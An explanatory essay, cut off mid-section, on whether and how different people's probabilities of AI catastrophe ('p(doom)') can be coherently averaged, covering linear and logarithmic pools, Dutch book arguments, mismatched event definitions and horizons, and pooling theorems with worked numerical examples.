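# Is it coherent to average different people's probabilities of AI catastrophe?

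## The estimates and the ways of combining them

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe. It is a credence, or degree of belief. AI researchers, company heads and commentators have published figures from near zero to near certainty. Survey organisers, research institutes and campaigners often combine such figures into one, which statisticians and philosophers call pooling. Different pooling rules can produce very different answers from the same estimates.

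### The estimates

The term "p(doom)" seems to have started with the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause, but users of the forum and AI researchers came to use the term for the risk from AI. It became widely known in 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn publicly of AI's dangers.

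In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned with a post that accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". In October, the economist Harford (2026) called the term P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

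Hubinger's figure is not unusual in the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hinton gave 10–20% on CNN in August 2026 and added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The most extreme estimates are much further apart. In April 2024, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave figures of below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and 99.999999% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, a small difference that matters under one common pooling rule.

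People also mean different things when they give a number. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash. Some estimates also already reflect other people's opinions. In June 2024 Hinton said his personal impression was that the risk was above 50%, but he put it at 10–20% after allowing for the views of others who thought it lower. Averaging his lower figure with theirs counts their opinions twice.

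### The rules

Most of the arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 5% means 1 to 19, and 0.1% means 1 to 999. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.9 and 0.1% becomes −6.9. The step from 5% to 0.1% is therefore larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 5%, although it covers 4.9 percentage points compared with 45.

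The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the forecasters' probabilities. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1 and reflect how much the person doing the pooling trusts each forecaster. With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary average.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean. One raises each forecaster's probability to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, does the same for every other possible outcome, and rescales so that the outcomes add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event the rescaling factor cancels as soon as one divides "yes" by "no", which leaves the weighted geometric mean of the odds. In logarithms that is a plain weighted average:

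log-odds(p) = w₁ × log-odds(p₁) + … + wₙ × log-odds(pₙ)

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe these two rules as by far the most studied. Survey organisers often prefer the median, the middle value when the estimates are put in order, because a single extreme answer cannot move it far.

A pooled probability can then be extremized, which means moving it away from a reference point, usually 50%, on the ground that forecasters with separate pieces of evidence know more together than their average reflects. The usual method multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Philosophers have also studied other rules. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities instead of averaging them and then rescales the result. *Opinion Pooling*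 (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) also covers imprecise probabilities, which give the group a set of probabilities instead of a single figure.

Suppose that three equally weighted forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 5 + 50)/3, or 18.4%, and their median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds is found by averaging the log-odds, which are −6.9, −2.9 and 0. The average is −3.28, which converts to odds of 0.037 and a probability of 3.6%. The arithmetic mean is therefore about five times as high as the probability from the geometric mean of odds, although both use the same three forecasts.

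The table shows these results next to an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, in which three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%.

| Rule | AI forecasters (0.1%, 5%, 50%) | Hurricane models (10%, 25%, 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 18.4% | 35% |
| Median | 5% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by a factor of 1.5 | 0.7% | 23% |
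| Multiplicative pool | 0.005% | 8% |

The two means nearly agree for the hurricane, and a governor deciding on an evacuation would probably do the same thing under either. They differ for AI because one forecaster's probability is close to zero. The forecaster at 50% contributes 16.7 of the 18.4 points in the arithmetic mean, so lowering the most sceptical forecast from 0.1% to 0.001% would barely change that mean, but it would cut the geometric mean of odds from 3.6% to 0.8%. The choice of rule also matters for real survey answers. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, their answers on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had a mean of 14.4% and a median of 5%.

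The logarithmic pool can give a higher number than the arithmetic mean. If LeCun's figure is taken as exactly 0.01% and Yampolskiy's as 99.99%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 50%. If Yampolskiy's figure is instead 99.999999%, the arithmetic mean is still 50%, but the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Hardly anyone could say what evidence separates the two versions of Yampolskiy's figure, yet the extra nines move the logarithmic pool from 50% to 99%. A defender of that rule can answer that the extra nines should count, because giving survival one chance in a hundred million is a much bolder claim than giving it one in ten thousand. Neyman and Roughgarden trace the difference to a value judgment about how much precision matters close to 0 and 1.

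Many people who write about forecasting recommend the geometric mean of odds as the default, but the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against this. In one of its examples, a person who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The linear pool gives that person 5.5%, and the logarithmic pool gives 3.2%.

### Coherence for one person

One person's credences are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the axioms as follows.

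- No probability is below 0.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If two things cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms concerns bets. It assumes that a person with a credence of 51% in a claim would pay up to 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. Suppose someone has a credence of 51% that AI will cause a catastrophe and 51% that it will not. A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on each, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person loses 2 cents whether or not there is a catastrophe. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose credences violate the axioms is exposed to a Dutch book. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse, that no finite set of bets at a person's own prices can guarantee a loss if those prices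 obey the axioms. Bruno de Finetti had introduced the word "coherent" in 1937 for credences that are safe from Dutch books.

The argument has known weaknesses. The person can refuse to bet, and a generous bookmaker could reverse the bets and give the person a sure gain. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti preferred a reading in which the loss matters less than the inconsistency behind it, which is that the buyer of the two tickets has paid $1.02 for something plainly worth $1.

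A similar argument applies to changes of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example that can be adapted to AI. Suppose a person gives rapid AI progress a probability of 20%, and gives catastrophe a conditional probability of 50% if progress is rapid. They also know that if they learn progress is rapid, they will move to 60% for catastrophe. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if progress is rapid. The bookmaker also buys from them, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale cancelled if progress is slow. If progress is slow, the person loses 2 cents. If it is rapid, they gain 8 cents on the first ticket, but then pay 60 cents for a catastrophe ticket like the one they sold for 50, so they again lose 2 cents. Coherence over time therefore requires a person who learns something to adopt the conditional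 probability they already held.

The probability axioms are easy to satisfy, so they can't be used to decide between estimates as different as 0.1% and 50%. A person who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% is coherent if they give 99.9% to no catastrophe, and a person who gives it 50% is coherent if they give the other 50% to no catastrophe.

The logarithmic pool needs a rescaling step because the geometric means of forecasters' probabilities can add up to less than 100%. The geometric mean of 0.1%, 5% and 50% is 2.9%, and the geometric mean of the same forecasters' probabilities of no catastrophe is 78%. These add up to 81%, so a group that adopted both would be as open to a sure loss as the buyer of the two tickets. Dividing each by 81% makes them add up to 100% and gives the 3.6% in the table.

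Some philosophers have tried to extend the betting argument from individuals to groups. Suppose one member has a credence of 5% in catastrophe and another has 50%. The second will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if catastrophe occurs, and the first will sell an identical ticket for 5 cents. Whether or not catastrophe occurs, the payouts cancel and the two together lose 45 cents. Ryder in 1981 and Gillies in 1991 pointed out that any disagreement about a probability makes such a loss possible. *Should we agree?* (2022) sets out the argument in full, as a case for the norm that members of a group should all agree, and then rejects it. One reason for doubt is that neither member has made both bets or contradicted themselves.

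The same essay treats an argument from accuracy more favourably. Under a suitable scoring measure, two people who disagree can always guarantee a better total score by adopting some common number. If the penalty is squared error, the pair at 5% and 50% would do better at 27.5% each, whether or not the catastrophe happens. This gives people who disagree a reason to pool their probabilities, but it does not settle which rule to use, because the best common number depends on the scoring measure. It is the linear pool under squared error and the logarithmic pool under a logarithmic score.

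### Three questions to ask of a pooled number

Different people's estimates may not be about the same event. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things people may mean, including death by AI within 5 to 10 years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, and death soon after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does. Hubinger spoke of every human dying within a decade, and Amodei of things going very badly, without a date. The average of their estimates, 10% and 25%, is 17.5%, but that isn't the probability of any one event. Definitions can also change when estimates are repeated. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's ten-year figure correctly, then restated it a few lines later as a risk by 2030.

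*Is the rule consistent?* Pooling coherent people's opinions can produce an incoherent one, as the plain geometric mean shows. Even a rule that satisfies the probability axioms at one moment may fail when forecasters learn something new. Suppose they all learn the result of a safety test. One could pool their old credences and then update the pooled number, or have each forecaster update first and then pool. If the two methods give different answers, the group's probability depends on the order of the steps, which has nothing to do with AI.

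People use probabilities of AI catastrophe to guide decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) reasons that work which lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. By the same arithmetic, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 150 million expected lives if the risk is 18.4%, and about 30 million if it is 3.6%. Both figures may justify a cheap measure, but the lower one may not justify an expensive measure that the higher one does.

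Shendruk doubts that the individual estimates contain any information, because nobody has measured or calculated them, and says that combining baseless numbers gives "a single baseless number". If the estimates contain no information, Shendruk is right, and no pooling rule can help. Whether they contain any is hard to test. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to a measurable outcome with a deadline, but Harford notes that this method is poorly suited to human extinction.

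Even a sound probability may not help with the decision at hand. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not ask what kind of machine would supply it. The company sold mainframes while the market was moving to laptops and game consoles. A pooled p(doom) could be as accurate as their forecast and still leave a government unsure whether to focus on controlling biological weapons, securing data centres or slowing the development of AI.

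## Whether the estimates are about the same thing

A usable probability of catastrophe must specify the event, the date by which it must happen, and the forecaster's assumptions about the world in the meantime. Many published figures lack at least one of these. Two people can then give different numbers without disagreeing, or the same number despite disagreeing a great deal, and the average won't show that either has happened.

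### Event, horizon and condition

The choice of event alone can change an estimate by a factor of thirty. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the general public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' median for 2050 was only 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

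Most statements of p(doom) concern extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose control of their future for good, though most of them may stay alive. LEAP defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. That definition excludes an AI takeover that disempowers people but spares their lives, and includes an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people, though it may leave the survivors in charge. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposes the term "p(catastrophe)" for an incident that kills 1% or more of the population, which he thinks is much likelier than extinction.

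Some definitions include harm without any deaths. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation that is harder to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy. The highest average, 21.5%, was for catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which would include a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody. The experts were estimating the harm from such capabilities, not the chance that AI gains them, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the result as a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that "could kill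 millions". Under LEAP's definitions, a $100 billion loss is enough only for the smaller harm event.

Time horizons vary as much. LEAP's experts gave medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for the same catastrophe. Many individuals give no date at all. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligence, has a list of estimates called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gives 50% there over "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gives about 20%, but the interviewer had asked how likely Krakovna was to die from AI before 2100. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 about extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, whenever that came. The estimates also date from different years. Dan Hendrycks, director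 of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his figure was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier.

An estimate can be conditional on something as simple as human-level AI being built, or on what people do about the danger. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of estimates. The first assumed business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The second assumed that people take practical precautions, and only five risks stayed above 10%. A newspaper that quotes a figure from either set beside somebody's unconditional p(doom) is comparing an estimate of what would happen under one assumption with a forecast of what will happen.

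### One person's several answers

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, published a list of his own probabilities because people kept misreading the few he had mentioned. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces them:

- AI takeover: 22%. This consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems go on to build.
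- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. This consists of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

"Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete, so the ten years begin at an unknown date. The three headline figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Christiano could honestly answer a question about p(doom) with 20%, 22% or 46%. Averaging his answer with a colleague's 5% gives 12.5% if he says 20% and 25.5% if he says 46%, even though both people's opinions are the same in either case.

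Lists of estimates do vary in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* prints both the 20% and the 46%. A few weeks before Christiano published the figures, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10–20%. The same list put Holden Karnofsky, then a leading funder of AI safety work, at 50% "on a somewhat related question". Even for the 46%, it is unclear exactly which outcomes count. A reader replied to Young that a dictatorship lasting a thousand years and then ending would be neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one.

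Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. In September 2026 he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). That warning is more urgent, but it concerns a different event and time horizon from anything on the 2023 list, so it can't be used to update the 22%.

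### Credences, risks within a world and conditional judgments

Even with the event and the date fixed, a percentage can be one of several kinds of thing. Suppose a researcher has two theories about how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend. If it is easy, the researcher thinks catastrophe has a 1% chance. If it is hard, the chance is 80%. The researcher gives the hard theory a probability of 25%. Their credence in catastrophe is then

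25% × 80% + 75% × 1% = 20.75%, or about 21%.

The 1% and the 80% are each the chance of catastrophe if one theory is correct. The 21% is the researcher's overall credence. A colleague with different views about AI might also say 21%, because they think every plausible theory implies about that risk. If new experiments show that the problem is hard, the researcher will move to 80%, while the colleague's estimate will hardly change. If an interviewer recorded the 80% while the researcher was describing the hard case, it could end up averaged with other people's overall credences.

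Ranges are ambiguous for the same reason. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, accepted "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as his range. This could describe a spread of risks across theories, or just an unwillingness to pick a number. Replacing it with its midpoint, 50%, would attribute to him an opinion he did not express. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* uses a distribution of possible risks instead of one figure.

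A conditional judgment gives the risk if some supposition holds, and the most useful suppositions are about things people can choose. (The risk if a particular theory of AI is true is also conditional, but nobody can choose which theory is true.) Christiano put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and at 15% with the efforts he expected. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent supposition, since companies would take some care just to make a good product.

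*If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures for p(doom) because a high figure may mean that a person thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or that it can but won't. For example, one person puts the risk at 70% whatever governments do. Another puts it at 10% if governments act and 85% if they don't, and gives a 20% chance that they act, which also comes to 70% overall (20% × 10% + 80% × 85%). The average of the two estimates is 70% as well, and it doesn't show that they disagree about whether government action would help.

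### Figures listed side by side

In November 2025, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). To show how seriously the field takes the danger, it cites three figures within a few lines of each other.

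| Figure | What the number is | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | One person's credence | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not given | Not given |
| AI researchers, 38% | Share of respondents who gave at least 10% | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | The long run | AI that can outperform humans on all tasks |
| Dario Amodei, 10–25% | One person's range | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not given | Not given |

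The 38% is the share of respondents who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, not itself a probability of catastrophe. The average answer could have been anywhere from 3.8%, if those respondents all said exactly 10% and everyone else said zero, to about 44%, if they all said 100% and everyone else said just under 10%. The median must have been below 10%, because fewer than half of the respondents gave 10% or more. A reader who mistook the 38% for a probability and averaged it with Bengio's 20% and the middle of Amodei's range would get 25%.

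The conditions differ too. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces the survey question, which had respondents assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. Bengio built his 20% from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. The chance that it would take longer therefore lowers his figure, whereas survey respondents had to set aside the chance that such AI never arrives.

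Scher and colleagues do not average the three figures, but they write that many experts put the chance of human extinction at "around" 10%, citing the researcher survey, Wikipedia's article on p(doom) and a campaign group's page of quotations. These sources mix extinction with other disasters. Later they call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but in their conclusion they write of a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" instead. Their policy argument may still hold. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, so a figure well below 10% would support their argument nearly as well. The sources they cite are decent evidence that prominent people are worried, but do not establish 10% as a probability of extinction.

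Organisations that define their own questions carefully can still misdescribe other people's estimates. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and contrasted this with the 2% that LEAP's experts gave to a catastrophe by 2050. Amodei had spoken of things going "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction. Some of the gap between him and the LEAP experts is surely real, but how much depends on what he meant. Axios also treated four men's estimates as a single position, though Amodei's was this same remark, Hinton's 10–20% was for extinction, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" was for an unspecified risk, and Hubinger's was for AI killing everyone within a decade.

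### Why conditional medians do not combine

LEAP's ninth wave avoids most of these problems. It has a defined event, fixed dates and described scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

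| Horizon | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that one reason is that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

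Calculating an overall risk from the 2% and the 10% for 2100 by giving each scenario a probability could be misleading. These median conditional forecasts may come from different people, who may disagree about how likely rapid progress is. A simplified example has three forecasters and only two possibilities, slow or rapid progress.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Own total |
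|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 50% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% | 9% |

Each person's total is calculated from their own row. For C, it is 10% × 40% + 90% × 10% = 13%. The median of the totals is 9%. Combining the medians of the other columns uses A's estimate for a rapid world and B's for a slow one. This gives 50% × 10% + 50% × 2% = 6%, which is neither the median total nor any forecaster's opinion.

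Arithmetic means also give the wrong total here. The mean chance of rapid progress is 50%, the mean risk if it is rapid is 17.3%, and the mean risk if it is slow is 4%. Together these give 10.7%, but the three people's totals average 8%. The error arises because C's 40% counts as much as the other forecasts for a rapid world, even though C thinks a rapid world unlikely. Weighting each conditional forecast by the probability its author gave to the condition corrects this. The mean risks become 9.3% if progress is rapid and 6.7% if it is slow, which combine to give the correct 8%. Medians have no general correction of this kind, so one has to work out each person's total first.

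LEAP's published medians show the same difficulty. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the conditional medians would be consistent with the unconditional ones only if the chance of rapid progress were 24% for the 2030 figures, 25% for 2050 and 37.5% for 2100. A coherent forecaster would use the same chance for all three, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 whatever the question's horizon. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes a LEAP question that also includes a moderate scenario. The panel's 23% for rapid progress can't serve as a weight either, because it is a forecast of how panellists will vote, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains.

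The institute did another calculation correctly. To find AI's share of the total risk of global catastrophe, it calculated that share for each respondent before taking the median. The median was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

### Impressions and adjusted views

Hinton's two figures mean different things. Above 50% is his estimate before allowing for other people's views, and 10–20% is his estimate after. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the higher figure, while Axios uses the lower. Someone who wants Hinton's overall advice should take the lower figure, but anyone pooling his estimate with other people's should prefer the higher one, because pooling already allows for other views.

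The average can change a lot when only some people defer to the group. Suppose five people independently form impressions of the risk, one at 50% and the other four at 5%, so the average is 14%. If the worried person then hears the others and moves to the group average of 14%, while the others still report 5%, the average of the reports is 6.8%, less than half the average of the impressions. The worried person's own impression now has a weight of 4% in the result, instead of an equal share of 20%, and each of the others has 24%.

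If all five move to the average, it stays at 14%, but their original disagreement disappears from the data. If people defer to somebody famous, the average moves towards that person's estimate. Suppose the famous person says 20%, and four others privately think 4% but move halfway towards that and say 12%. The reports average 13.6%, although the private impressions average 7.2%.

Some methods are designed to get people to adjust their estimates. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see their peers' answers and reasons, and can revise over several rounds. This can remove disagreements that come from misreading a definition. But the spread of the final answers no longer shows how far apart the experts were at the start, and the experts have already influenced one another, which matters when their answers are pooled with other surveys. An undated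 set of slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, lists dependence between estimates among the reasons a collection may overstate agreement. The simplest remedy is to ask people for their estimates both before and after adjusting for others' views, as Hinton gave them.

### Which figures can be converted

The same slides suggest sorting estimates into categories and then extrapolating, with stated assumptions, until there are many estimates of a few comparable quantities. Conditional estimates are the easiest to convert. If someone gives a 40% risk if superintelligence arrives by 2100, a 2% risk otherwise, and a 50% chance that it arrives by then, their overall estimate is 21%. All three numbers have to come from the same person, because using a colleague's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive repeats the mistake of combining medians.

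Converting a horizon takes an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If it is constant, a probability p over t years becomes

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

over T years. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade would then be more than 54% by 2100. But if Hubinger thinks the danger lies almost entirely in the next few years, the figure for 2100 would be little higher than the one for the decade. LEAP's answers show that the assumption sometimes works. Starting from the experts' unconditional 0.3% by 2030, a constant risk gives 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100, close to the 2% and 5% they reported. Starting from their 1% for rapid progress, it gives about 15% by 2100, and they reported 10%. A conversion of this kind should come with a range.

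When two probabilities are for different events, one often gives only a limit on the other. If everyone dies, then most people die, so Christiano's 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI is an upper limit on his probability of extinction in that period. Estimating the probability of extinction would also require his probability that a disaster on that scale kills everyone. The probability of AI takeover does not set an upper limit on the probability that 10% of humanity dies, or vice versa, because either can happen without the other.

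Anyone who has the survey's individual answers can replace the 38% with a proper mean or median, though the result would still be about an "extremely bad" outcome and not extinction alone. Vague statements have no such data behind them, so only Amodei can say how much of his 25% is for extinction, and by what date.

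## Theorems about averaging probabilities and log-odds

Even when people answer exactly the same question, combining their answers requires a rule. Since the 1960s, statisticians and philosophers have listed properties that a good rule should have and worked out which rules have them. No rule that yields a single figure has all of these properties, and the linear and logarithmic pools lack different ones.

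An example with two forecasters, A and B, shows most of the differences. Both think AI can cause a catastrophe only if progress is rapid. A gives rapid progress a probability of 80%, and catastrophe a probability of 50% if progress is rapid. B's figures are 20% and 5%. The table shows the probabilities these imply for three outcomes, and the results of pooling them with equal weights.

| | Rapid progress, catastrophe | Rapid progress, no catastrophe | Slow progress |
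|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 20.5% | 29.5% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.6% | 37.3% | 54.1% |

For the logarithmic pool, the geometric means of the three columns are 6.3%, 27.6% and 40%. They add up to 73.9%, and dividing each by that total gives the last row.

### Averaging one event at a time

Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, found conditions under which a group that acts on a weighted average of its members' opinions does at least as well as it would by following its worst member. That is a modest guarantee, and it doesn't single out the linear pool. Stronger results came in 1980 and 1981, when János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that only linear pools have both of these properties:

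- **Eventwise independence.** The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that people give to that event.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone has the same probabilities for everything, the pool has them too.

The idea of the proof is short. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe through a takeover or through human misuse, but not both. The pooled probability of catastrophe must then equal the pooled probability of takeover plus that of misuse. If everyone gives misuse 0%, unanimity requires a pooled figure of 0% for misuse, so the rule for "catastrophe" must treat a list of numbers exactly as the rule for "takeover" does. By the same reasoning it must match the rule for "misuse". One function D therefore serves for every event, and

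D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y),

where x and y are the lists of people's probabilities for takeover and for misuse. The only functions of this kind that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. The weights add up to 1 because D has to give 100% when everyone says 100%.

The theorem requires unanimity as well as eventwise independence, because a rule that ignored everyone and always reported the same probabilities would still satisfy eventwise independence. It also requires at least three possible outcomes, as Dietrich and List point out. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the two pooled probabilities only have to add up to 100%, and averaging log-odds meets that requirement too. A survey with a single yes-or-no question about AI can therefore average probabilities or log-odds without violating either condition. The theorem starts to matter when the survey asks about two kinds of catastrophe,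 because there are then at least three outcomes.

The median is eventwise independent and respects unanimity, but it isn't a linear pool, so with three outcomes it sometimes gives incoherent probabilities.

| | Takeover | Misuse disaster | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Forecaster 2 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Forecaster 3 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 75% |

The medians add up to 85%. Two of the three forecasters give a 25% chance to a disaster of one kind or the other, so the median for "either disaster" is 25%, although the median for each kind is 5%. From the same survey, a newspaper could honestly report the chance of disaster as 25%, or as 10% by adding the medians for the two kinds.

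Ordinary averages are guaranteed to be coherent only if everyone is coherent and answers every question. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example with two events. Alice gives the first event 75% and the second 20%. Bob gives the first 60%, and gives 40% to both happening. Chris gives 0% to the second and 0% to both. The averages are 10% for the second event and 20% for both events together, which is impossible. The paper corrects this by finding the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from what people said, which moves both figures to 15%. AI surveys that let respondents skip questions can run into the same problem.

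Dietrich and List give two practical reasons to want eventwise independence. A panel can consider one event at a time, and nobody can change the group's probability for one event by adding others to the list. But they doubt that the property makes sense for every event. The group's probability of "snow or wind" should arguably depend on what people think about snow and about wind separately, not just on the probability each person gives to "snow or wind". The linear pool also has to give each person the same weight on every event, because weights that vary by event can make the pooled probabilities fail to sum to 1. An expert on biological weapons therefore gets the same weight on AI takeover as on engineered pandemics.

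The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member of a group repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's until all agree. In 1981, Keith Lehrer and Wagner used linear pooling to build a general theory of consensus. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) proves that people still end up agreeing if they give more weight to opinions close to their own. Under this method, forecasters who start at 90%, 20% and 5% converge on about 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 38%. The forecaster at 90% loses influence just for being far from the others, which would be a bad reason to discount somebody's warning about AI. The proof that the group will agree is also no evidence that its forecast will be right.

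### When new evidence arrives

Suppose A and B learn that progress is rapid. A's probability of catastrophe becomes 50% and B's becomes 5%, so the average is 27.5%. An institute that had averaged their opinions beforehand would have assigned 50% to rapid progress and 20.5% to rapid progress and catastrophe together. Updating on the same news would give it 20.5/50, or 41%, instead of 27.5%, even though the people and weights are the same.

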